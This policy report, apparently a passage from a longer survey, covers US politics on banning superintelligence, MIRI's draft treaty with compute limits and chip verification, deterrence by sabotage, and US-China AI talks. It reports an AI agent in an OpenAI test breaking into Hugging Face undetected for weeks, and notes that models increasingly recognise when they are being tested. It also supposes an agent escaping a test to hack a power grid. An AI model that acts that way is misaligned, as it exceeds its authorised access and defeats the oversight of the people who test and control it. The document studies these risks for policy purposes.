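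The effect on candidates is harder to judge. In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him 50% to 45.1%. Gina Hinojosa, who promised a moratorium, became the first Democrat in three decades to win the Texas governorship. Slade and colleagues, writing for the progressive outlet More Perfect Union, found that at least 47 winners of congressional races had backed a federal moratorium, and that 17 of them took seats from the other party.

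But they counted only winners, in a year when Democrats did well almost everywhere. To show that the moratorium helped, they would have to compare Democrats who supported it with Democrats in similar districts who didn't. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* quotes one investment analyst who thought the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump, but it also reports analysts' caution that many other issues shaped them.

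The anger is still politically useful to people with larger aims, including Sanders, whose data centre bill also cites the danger to humanity. Landes (2026) argues in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the local backlash gives Congress leverage over siting, taxes and utilities but does not create a consensus on frontier models.

### What the winners want

The day after the election, Yassamin Ansari wrote on X that a pause on advanced AI, regulation of an "out of control industry" and a ban on superintelligence should be at the "top of the Democratic agenda on day 1", according to The Standard. The bill she sponsors addresses both the industry and the technology.

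Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports a reply from a man who said he had terminal lung cancer and asked Ansari to reconsider because research using AI might save him. Ansari leads no committee or subcommittee, so she cannot put the bill on the agenda herself.

Her party has not adopted her priorities. In early December the Associated Press found no clear consensus among Democrats on what AI legislation should contain. The leading proposals were federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reporting and transparency rules. Some legislators also want companies to keep a "kill switch" to stop their own systems after a breach. The kill switch directly addresses loss of control, while the other proposals could serve many purposes.

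Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, had been noncommittal even on the more modest matter of Republican attempts to block state AI laws. When asked about them in December 2025, he said the issue "hasn't been brought to the leadership level yet", according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate banking committee, did call for binding laws in December 2026. Her example was Nvidia's chief executive and the danger of chips reaching China, so her argument was about whether companies can police themselves, not whether people can control AI.

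Possible presidential candidates for 2028 moved faster. The Los Angeles Times reported that Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland, announced on 22 September a plan to regulate AI, and that Gavin Newsom of California also offered proposals that month. These proposals don't necessarily show concern about extinction, since a plan to regulate AI may deal only with jobs, children or electricity. In September 2025, however, Newsom signed a California law, written by Wiener, that requires large developers to address catastrophic risks, including a model evading its developer's control.

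Jon Ossoff, the Georgia senator whom commentators mention as another contender, said on the night he won re-election, "Tech titans build bunkers while warning the artificial intelligence they're creating risks human extinction." Like Sanders, he linked the danger to resentment of the very rich, and most voters may hear about the danger in this way.

A new group called Irreplaceable is trying to build mass support for halting frontier AI. In the first week of December it launched a campaign costing at least $1 million, modelled on the 1980s movement to freeze nuclear arsenals. In November 1982, voters approved a nuclear freeze in eight of the nine states where it was on the ballot. The local measures of November 2026 let voters decide only on data centres, not on AI development itself.

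## Proposed treaties and how they would be verified

Any treaty against a race to superintelligence has to set a limit and give each country a way to check that the others keep to it. In autumn 2025, campaigners launched two public appeals, one for a prohibition and one for red lines. That November, four researchers published a complete treaty text, with numerical limits on training and rules for inspecting data centres.

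### The two calls of autumn 2025

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be done "safely and controllably", and until there is "strong public buy-in". Its introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Sanders and Casar's bill would cover much weaker systems, since developing AI that exceeds people in most domains would violate it.

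Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, among the first signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported that the signatories included five Nobel laureates and described the group as the broadest ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition.

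The statement does not specify how to judge whether its two conditions for lifting the prohibition, scientific consensus and public buy-in, have been met. AI researchers' estimates of the risk differ so widely that a consensus seems unlikely soon. "Public buy-in" could mean a referendum, an opinion poll or the consent of unelected governments. This vagueness made the statement easier to sign, but it could also keep a prohibition in force long after the danger had passed.

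The statement has influenced American bills more than diplomacy. Sanders cited it in his data centre bill, but his later ban leaves out the statement's two conditions.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asks governments to agree on red lines for AI, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland. Jakub Pachocki and Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI and Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, also signed. The Chinese signatories include Xue Lan, Yi Zeng and the AI developer Z.ai.

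The organisers, two non-profits called the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, do not endorse any particular red line, but they give examples. Some would restrict how people use AI, such as letting it decide to launch nuclear weapons. Others would restrict the systems themselves. One would prohibit AI that can replicate or significantly improve itself "without explicit human authorization". Companies that automate their own research could continue under that rule, because their managers have authorised it. Another would prohibit systems that people cannot immediately shut down after losing control of them. This rule would have helped little with the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice it.

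By mid-2026, the campaign reported six workshops in five countries and contacts with diplomats from more than twenty. Participants repeatedly raised the same dangers, including loss of control, hacking and weapons of mass destruction. The organisers hoped for a UN General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by willing governments by the end of 2026. Either would only open negotiations, so the 31 December deadline will almost certainly pass without the enforceable agreement the signatories asked for.

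A red line on behaviour is also hard to check in advance. Inspectors could find out what a system can do only after somebody had built it, and models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. The most detailed treaty draft therefore limits what goes into an AI system.

### The MIRI draft: training and chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost any other organisation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by four MIRI staff, proposes fifteen treaty articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, keeps the limits from the 2025 draft.

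| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Inspectors must approve the run and may monitor it |
| Over 10^24 | Banned |
| Over 10^23, when further training a finished model | Banned |

The upper limit on training compute is a tenth of the one in Sanders and Casar's bill and about a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They set the limit low because better training methods could produce more capable models with the same compute.

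People could keep using existing models. Between 50 and 100 of these were already over the limit by mid-2025, and developers had released many of them for anyone to download, so no government could recall them. The stricter limit on further training would stop anyone from making them much stronger.

To train a model in the middle band, a developer would hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the computation. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. If the model began to show worrying abilities, a technical body could halt the run. That body could also grant exceptions for safe uses, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

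The draft would require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. Owners of small clusters might have to move them to a larger data centre but could still use them remotely.

New chips would be monitored from the factory onwards, and countries outside the treaty could not normally buy them. A government that wants modern AI chips would therefore have a reason to join.

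### Limits on research

Restricting hardware alone would not work for long, because the computation needed for a given capability has been falling by about two-thirds a year. It can also drop suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

One draft treaty would restrict research that makes general AI systems more capable or cheaper to train. It would also restrict work on better AI chips and on methods for spreading a training run across many small sites. Governments would have to prevent people from funding, publishing or teaching the prohibited parts of this research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

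Scher and colleagues think this is enforceable because few people can do the work. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview them and keep track of who employs them.

The United States has restricted knowledge before. Under a 1946 law, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, even outside government. Courts have not settled whether this violates the constitutional protection of free speech, because the government dropped its best-known case, against a magazine in 1979, before the Supreme Court could rule. AI research would be harder to contain because much of it is already public, and a researcher can test a new training idea on hardware that has many innocent uses.

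### Who would decide and who could use force

The United States and China would start as the only members of the executive council, and both would have to agree before it could act. Other countries could join the treaty without joining the council. This arrangement reflects who leads in AI, but the other members would have to accept limits that two governments could change.

A country that suspected a secret project could request a challenge inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours. But the council must approve each inspection unanimously, which weakens the system because either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The treaty banning chemical weapons has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it. If an inspection were blocked, the United States and China would still have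 their own spies, and the veto itself would look suspicious.

Under the draft, members would first use sanctions and other pressure against a state that refuses to stop. As a last resort, any member could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. It would have to publish its reasons, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the action only afterwards, and if the member that took it had a council seat, it could presumably veto any finding against itself.

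Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and many lawyers would deny that training an AI model is one. The promise not to retaliate also wouldn't bind a country that had never joined. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed state could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty aims to prevent.

A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and sanctions did not make it disarm.

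A commenter under *New report*, an online post announcing the draft, responds to the complaint that it has no exit plan by saying that the governing body could relax the rules once developers present credible evidence of safety. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions, such as years of demonstrated success in controlling AI, but leave the decision to future leaders. As with inspections, the United States and China would both have to agree, so either could prolong the ban.

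### Other drafts

ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, calls for countries to immediately pass laws and set up institutions intended to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. International bodies would then keep rivalries and rogue projects from undermining those measures. This order resembles that of the Sanders–Casar bill and has the same weakness, which is that the first countries to act would have no assurance that others would follow. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

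Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, had earlier drafted a treaty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes banning AI development above an agreed amount of computation but leaves countries to negotiate the agency that would enforce the ban.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes regulating powerful AI systems rather than banning them. According to a summary in *New AI safety treaty paper out*, developers could exceed a compute threshold if they accepted rigorous oversight, including audits of their models and information security. More governments might sign such a treaty because they would not have to give up the most powerful systems. But the treaty would depend on auditors being able to tell whether a system is safe, and MIRI argues for a ban mainly on the grounds that nobody can do this.

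The post *Local Detours on A Narrow Path* argues that ControlAI's plan makes unrealistic assumptions about one-party states such as China. For example, a treaty may require a national regulator, but a regulator that answers to the ruling party cannot easily expose that party's own secret project. Foreign inspectors and independent intelligence therefore matter more than they would in a treaty among democracies.

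### How many chips, for how long

Inspectors need to know how large a hidden cluster would have to be. If *L* is the limit on operations, *n* the number of chips and *s* the useful operations each chip performs per second, the number of days needed to reach the limit is

*L* / (*n* × *s* × 86,400).

Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 performs about 9.9 × 10^14 useful operations a second, using low-precision arithmetic at half the chip's peak speed. At 8.6 × 10^19 operations a day, one chip would take about 11,700 days to reach 10^24 operations, and a thousand chips would take about 11.7 days.

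| H100 chips | Time to 10^22 | Time to 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days |
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours |

Each run would take about two and a half times as long with more precise arithmetic, at the 4 × 10^14 operations a second used earlier for the Sanders–Casar limit.

The table shows why the draft exempts clusters of up to 16 chips. One would have to run for two years to pass the limit, and few people would do that. A larger cluster would leave little time to intervene. An accused country would have five days to explain itself, and in that time 10,000 hidden chips could do four times the permitted computation. Passing the limit would not be a disaster in itself, because models already in use took more computation to train, but inspectors would need to find the chips before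 a training run started.

Better training methods would also undermine the exemption. If the computation needed fell by two-thirds a year for four years, 16 chips could do in nine days what now takes them two years. The limits on research are meant to prevent this.

### Finding the chips

The supply chain is the best place to start verification, because few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Investigators could follow sales records from factory to buyer and compare them with what each country declares. Taiwan's disputed status is an obstacle, though Taiwan already lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear sites without belonging to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

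The records have gaps. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would supply a hundred clusters of 1,000 chips, each of which could reach the draft's limit in 12 days. China is also developing its own chip industry, and outsiders would find its records harder to trust.

Investigators can find the largest data centres by their electricity use. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 10,000 of them use 7 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can detect the power lines and the heat, and inspectors could visit any aluminium smelter or other heavy user that might be hiding a data centre. But sixteen chips draw only about 11 kilowatts, no more than some home chargers for electric cars. To find sites with fewer than about 1,000 chips, investigators would have to rely mainly on sales records, inspections and whistleblowers.

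Scher and colleagues expect governments to register clusters of 10,000 chips on the first day, those of 1,000 by day 10 and those of 100 by day 100. They do not expect governments to reach the smallest clusters the draft covers, about 16 chips, until the second year, after the draft's 120-day deadline.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Verifying a treaty requires knowing what a data centre is used for as well as where it is, because the same chips can answer customers' questions or train a new model. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that telling harmless AI work from dangerous work is difficult. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so connecting them with slow cables could prevent large training runs while allowing ordinary use. This may stop working if training methods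 change.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the fullest study of verification, divides the problem in two. Inspectors must check that the declared work was what the operator claimed and that nobody did undeclared work.

For the declared work, an operator could save copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors would choose some intervals at random, repeat the calculations on computers that both sides trust, and see whether they arrive at the next saved copy. If the operator has falsified a fraction *f* of the intervals, *n* checks will catch at least one with probability

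1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If 5% of the intervals were falsified, 60 checks would expose the fraud about 95% of the time. But the same calculation on AI chips can give slightly different results each time even when nobody is cheating, and a cheat might design data to pass the test. Baker and colleagues list both as research problems.

Repeating declared work would not reveal a secret job running beside it, so inspectors would add up the declared work and compare the total with what the chips could have done, judging from their power use. The comparison would have to be very accurate. A site with 10,000 chips has 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month, and a secret run of 10^24 operations would use 11,700 of them, or 3.9%. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same run would use only 0.39%, which an operator might easily pass off as breakdowns or idle time.

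Baker and colleagues propose six methods, or layers, each of which could eventually provide separate evidence.

| Layer | How it would work | State in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a record of what they run | Some features common, but serious security problems unsolved |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips | Could fit existing chips; needs development |
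| Power and other sensors | Inspectors compare physical measurements with declared work | Could fit existing chips; needs development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Ready; depends on how loyal the staff are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Feasible now; depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Governments spy on one another | In use; others cannot easily check the findings |

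Governments could immediately start on the three layers that rely on people. A determined state could probably cheat the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. Scher and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Onni Aarne and others, expect that it will take two to five years to develop chips that can report securely on their own use, and more time after that to manufacture them or adapt old ones. Until then, they propose keeping inspectors at the sites and switching off any chips whose use nobody can verify.

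Baker and colleagues' methods are also meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months, while 1,000 chips could exceed MIRI's limit in 12 days. Verification may therefore become reliable for frontier training well before it can support a ban as strict as MIRI's. A treaty with a higher limit would be easier to enforce but would leave less margin for error about which systems are dangerous.

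### What inspectors could count in 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It resulted from the talks that Sanders cites as a precedent. Each side declared how many missiles and launchers it had and where they were. Inspectors from each side then counted the other's missiles and launchers and watched it destroy them. The two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991.

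Inspectors also waited outside a former missile factory in each country for 13 years. They could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, but they could not roam the plant. That was enough because the missiles were large and had no civilian use, so a single one in the wrong place proved a violation.

AI chips resemble missiles in a few ways that are useful for verification. They are physical objects made in a small number of factories, and large groups of them need buildings that satellites can see. But an inspector who finds a thousand chips still has to learn what they were recently used for to know whether there was a violation.

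A trained model is even harder to control. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors can confirm that a missile has been destroyed by watching someone cut it up, but nobody can prove that a deleted model has no copies. The MIRI draft therefore concentrates on preventing new models.

A better algorithm developed anywhere in the world can also make every existing chip more dangerous overnight, whereas a new idea did not suddenly double the range of existing missiles. The missiles belonged to the two governments that signed the treaties, but most AI chips belong to companies, which have trade secrets to protect from inspectors and from each other.

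The nuclear agency's inspections are a closer precedent, because uranium and chips both have peaceful and dangerous uses. The agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. Its inspectors can weigh and measure uranium, but there is no comparable way to measure a computation.

The 1987 treaty did not last either. The United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of testing a missile beyond the permitted range. Inspectors could not have established this by counting missiles, and an AI treaty would depend even more on facts that counting cannot establish.

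Scher and colleagues acknowledge that precedents show such a plan can be carried out, but not that it will be effective. History shows that rivals can accept intrusive checks when they fear a weapon enough, but it is much weaker evidence that the checks would work on software.

### Deterrence instead of a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect threats to restrain countries sooner than treaties will. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, now leads AI development at Meta. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

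Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that no great power would let a rival either gain sole control of superintelligence or lose control of it. If one country got close, others would sabotage its project, first with covert cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing its data centres. They expect this threat to deter any country from making a determined attempt, and believe that the necessary means of sabotage already exist. They also want governments to keep AI chips away from terrorists and to strengthen their own industries. Under their plan, countries would keep competing under the threat of sabotage, and none would have to stop developing AI.

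The main advantage of deterrence by sabotage is that it requires no trust or signatures. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier (case A), racing always earns 1 point more than holding back. If a sabotaged racer loses 3 points and rivals detect the race with probability *d*, the expected loss from sabotage is 3*d*, so holding back is better once *d* is above one third.

A treaty's penalties deter in the same way, so both approaches depend on detection. Under a treaty, countries declare their chips and admit inspectors. With deterrence alone, each government has to judge from intelligence how close a rival is to superintelligence, which the rival's own engineers may disagree about. It could strike too early and attack another great power over an ordinary AI product, or wait until its threat is useless.

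Nuclear deterrence gave each side a clear event to respond to, a missile launch, whereas AI progress is gradual. Much of that progress also consists of ideas, which would survive the bombing of a data centre. Sabotage might delay a project by months, but the target could then rebuild somewhere hidden or better defended. The threat of sabotage also doesn't protect against a system that escapes control before anyone regards it as a superintelligence.

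MIRI's draft also includes a form of deterrence, since it permits attacks, but members would know the limits in advance and would have to take several steps before using force. Scher and colleagues mention a less violent option, in which the United States and China install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips. Such switches would provide deterrence without bombs if engineers could make them secure, though neither military would readily give a rival that power.

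### The charge of surveillance

The draft treaty would leave home computers alone, and almost nobody owns 16 H100s. Critics' fear that a ban would need a police state to enforce it is therefore exaggerated at present for ordinary users. Baker and colleagues likewise propose checking only very large projects, using methods that confirm what a model is without revealing its contents. They would also require several parties to approve any use of the system to shut chips down.

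The charge is much stronger for the treatment of researchers. Inspectors would question people who have broken no law and track their careers, and governments would punish some kinds of teaching and publication. The draft would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum abroad. But it would let a researcher's own government supervise interviews, and few people would reveal a secret state project with an official listening.

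Scher and colleagues answer that continuing on the current course is the greater threat to freedom, because whoever controls a superintelligence could gain permanent power over everyone else. They suggest that as few as one to ten people might hold that power. This is a fair reply to someone who expects companies to control superintelligence, but it is an odd argument for MIRI to rely on, since its main reason for a ban is that nobody would control a superintelligence.

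A better reply is the warning in Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* that the resources needed to build superintelligence could shrink within a few years until monitoring becomes impossible. Governments that wanted to prevent superintelligence would then have to watch ordinary computers as well as data centres. Restricting a few thousand researchers now could spare everyone else that surveillance later, if the restrictions held. If they only slowed research, governments would have put the researchers under surveillance and might still face demands to monitor everyone else's computers.

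## Talks between the United States and China

By December 2026 the American and Chinese governments had agreed to discuss the dangers of AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and to keep people involved in major military decisions. Neither had accepted any limit on the AI systems its companies may build. MIRI's draft treaty would require both to accept such limits.

### From Geneva to Beijing

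American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They announced no joint commitments and did not hold a second round before President Joe Biden left office. Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting.

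The Lima understanding rules out letting a machine order a nuclear launch, which is one way AI could kill a great many people. It covers no other decision and has no means of verification. AI could still analyse the warning data, and a president with only minutes to respond to a reported attack might approve whatever the software recommended.

AI came up again before Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* cites a Wall Street Journal report that both governments were considering putting AI on the agenda. The summit's clearest results were boards for trade and investment. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists better communication about AI risks among the joint results of the May summit and the next one, in September. The presidents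 agreed on specific arrangements at the September summit.

### The September agreement

Xi made a state visit to Washington in late September 2026. Just before the visit, the two countries' trade negotiators discussed AI during their economic consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side. In April, when Sanders invited two Chinese scientists to a panel, Bessent had objected to foreigners telling the United States how to regulate AI, but that objection does not rule out talks between governments.

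The White House announced that Presidents Trump and Xi would create a channel for AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). They would also hold a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, noted that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share.

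By China's account, as reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of the technology. The word "continue" may mean that Beijing counts the 2024 Geneva talks as the start of the dialogue, which Bessent presented as new.

The governments also use different names for the talks. The Americans call them the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports a White House claim that both leaders agreed on the term. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, who called them the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" three days after the summit. The Chinese name is more accurate, because Trump's administration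 uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. The American name therefore does not mean that the two governments are negotiating over superintelligence in the sense of Sanders's bill.

Bessent said that future talks could cover how to respond to uncontrollable autonomous agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. At home, Trump had largely dismissed the first of these dangers.

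### How an incident channel would work

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but it did not limit weapons. They first agreed to cap missile launchers nine years later. An AI incident channel likewise lets governments exchange information during a crisis, but a government could use it faithfully while its companies trained ever larger models.

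The channel could still prevent a war. Suppose an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power grid without anyone's orders. Chinese officials would see an attack from American computers and might retaliate. American officials could persuade them to wait by quickly explaining that the agent had escaped a test and how to block it.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the two countries would first need to make their large AI companies report serious incidents to their governments. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and probably assign technical staff to the work. Triolo thought unauthorised access by an autonomous agent was likely to prompt a notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the threshold to be higher,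 such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

If the victim had been Chinese, the break-in at Hugging Face would have met Triolo's threshold, but not necessarily Chan's. But a hotline would not have helped at first, because OpenAI was slow to notice the breach. China already requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. In Washington, rules on reporting AI incidents were still only bills and drafts.

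A warning must also be believable. The country that receives it may suspect the sender of passing off a deliberate attack as an accident, and the sender may not want to reveal how its systems work or where they are weak. Triolo said the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. Political disputes could also interrupt it. China declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, and it suspended talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

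### What happened in November

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he wanted and expected the two countries to use their next meeting to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in command. Such an exchange would partly meet the first of Sanders's three demands from May, which was for technical exchange and red lines, but it would not produce the treaty he also wanted.

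Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

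The presidents discussed AI by the November deadline. Press reports of the meeting do not describe a separate session of the dialogue between officials or say that the incident channel had started operating. The White House had not issued its own account when the first reports appeared.

Bessent described the most specific result in a CNBC interview on 20 November, saying the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement is much broader than the Lima understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is also less firm, because neither side included it in a written statement after the talks (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

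TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide which operations are "major" and how much human participation is enough. A general is involved whether he spends an hour examining a plan or presses "approve" two seconds after a machine recommends an attack. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. An army that values speed has a reason to prefer the quick approval.

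At the summit, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report from that week in which he said that he and Xi both wanted regulations. He might favour rules that each country writes for itself and reject international ones. If so, the talks could produce parallel national rules, but probably not a treaty with inspectors.

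The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their arrangements depend heavily on their personal relationship, as Trump acknowledged when he told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research said in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Trump had less room to deliver on his promises after losing the midterms.

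### China's official position

Chinese leaders have used the phrase "under human control" since at least October 2023, when Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, but their diplomatic texts give much more space to development and access.

| Text | On safety and control | On development and access |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | AI should always remain under human control | All countries have equal rights to develop and use AI |
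| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | One of 13 points covers safety, including risk assessment, testing and emergency response | Most other points cover innovation, infrastructure, data, industry and help for poorer countries |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Warns of loss of control that could threaten human survival | Seeks to balance safety with innovation |

The third text shows that Chinese officials have considered the danger to humanity, but it is technical guidance from a national standards body, and companies do not have to follow it. The Action Plan, which Beijing addressed to the rest of the world, does not mention extinction or propose a limit on the size of training runs.

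Premier Li Qiang presented the plan in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably headquartered there. The organisation would help countries coordinate rules and standards and give developing countries better access to AI. China did not propose that it carry out inspections. Guo Jiakun also wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, which is hard to reconcile with Trump's remarks in Shenzhen.

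Equal access is a serious aim for countries that have neither chips nor leading companies. It also suits China, which objects to American export controls and wants foreign customers for its models. And it makes a freeze harder for China to accept. If both countries stopped at their present levels, the United States would keep its lead, and China would give up the equal right to develop AI set out in its own initiative.

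China has more binding domestic rules on AI than the United States has at the federal level. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Later rules require labels on AI-generated content and restrict chatbots that imitate human companions. These measures mainly concern the content AI produces for the public, including whether it respects "core socialist values". The 2023 rules exempt systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public. They would not cover an internal test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in, though other Chinese laws punish hacking.

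China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 also aims for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

Xue Lan, who chairs the national expert committee, told Sanders in April that this approach was an attempt to balance innovation and safety. According to his account in Pekingnology, the government issues rules quickly even if they have gaps, revises them as the technology changes, works with companies to identify risks, and avoids heavy punishment unless there is a clear danger to the public. He admitted that the system had weaknesses. This flexibility works for problems that regulators can correct later, but they could not correct an irreversible loss of control.

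Zeng Yi, whom Western sources usually call Yi Zeng, has expressed stronger concerns than those in the official texts. He said that nobody has scientific evidence of how to keep superintelligence safe, and that people could lose control by handing decisions to AI or by failing to notice when they should intervene. He also argued from the work of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing that a mathematical proof of complete safety may be impossible.

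That argument proves less than it seems to, because Turing showed only that no single procedure can predict the behaviour of every possible program. Engineers can still prove things about particular programs that they design to be verifiable. Today's AI systems are hard to verify mainly because nobody designed their inner workings in detail.

Zeng does not want to give up powerful AI. He hopes for a scientific breakthrough that would create a "super altruistic" system people could live alongside. His views are closer to the October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which he supports, than to the permanent ban in Sanders's bill. He and Xue advise and influence the Chinese government, but neither speaks for it.

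### Can either side bind the other?

Critics of an agreement expect China to sign it and then cheat. They can point to September 2015, when Xi and Barack Obama promised that their governments would not use hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Researchers saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, though the decline had begun before the promise. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

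That promise did not include inspections. China has accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and international inspectors have visited its chemical plants since the late 1990s. The record is a good reason to distrust Chinese promises that nobody can verify, but it does not show that China would refuse all verification.

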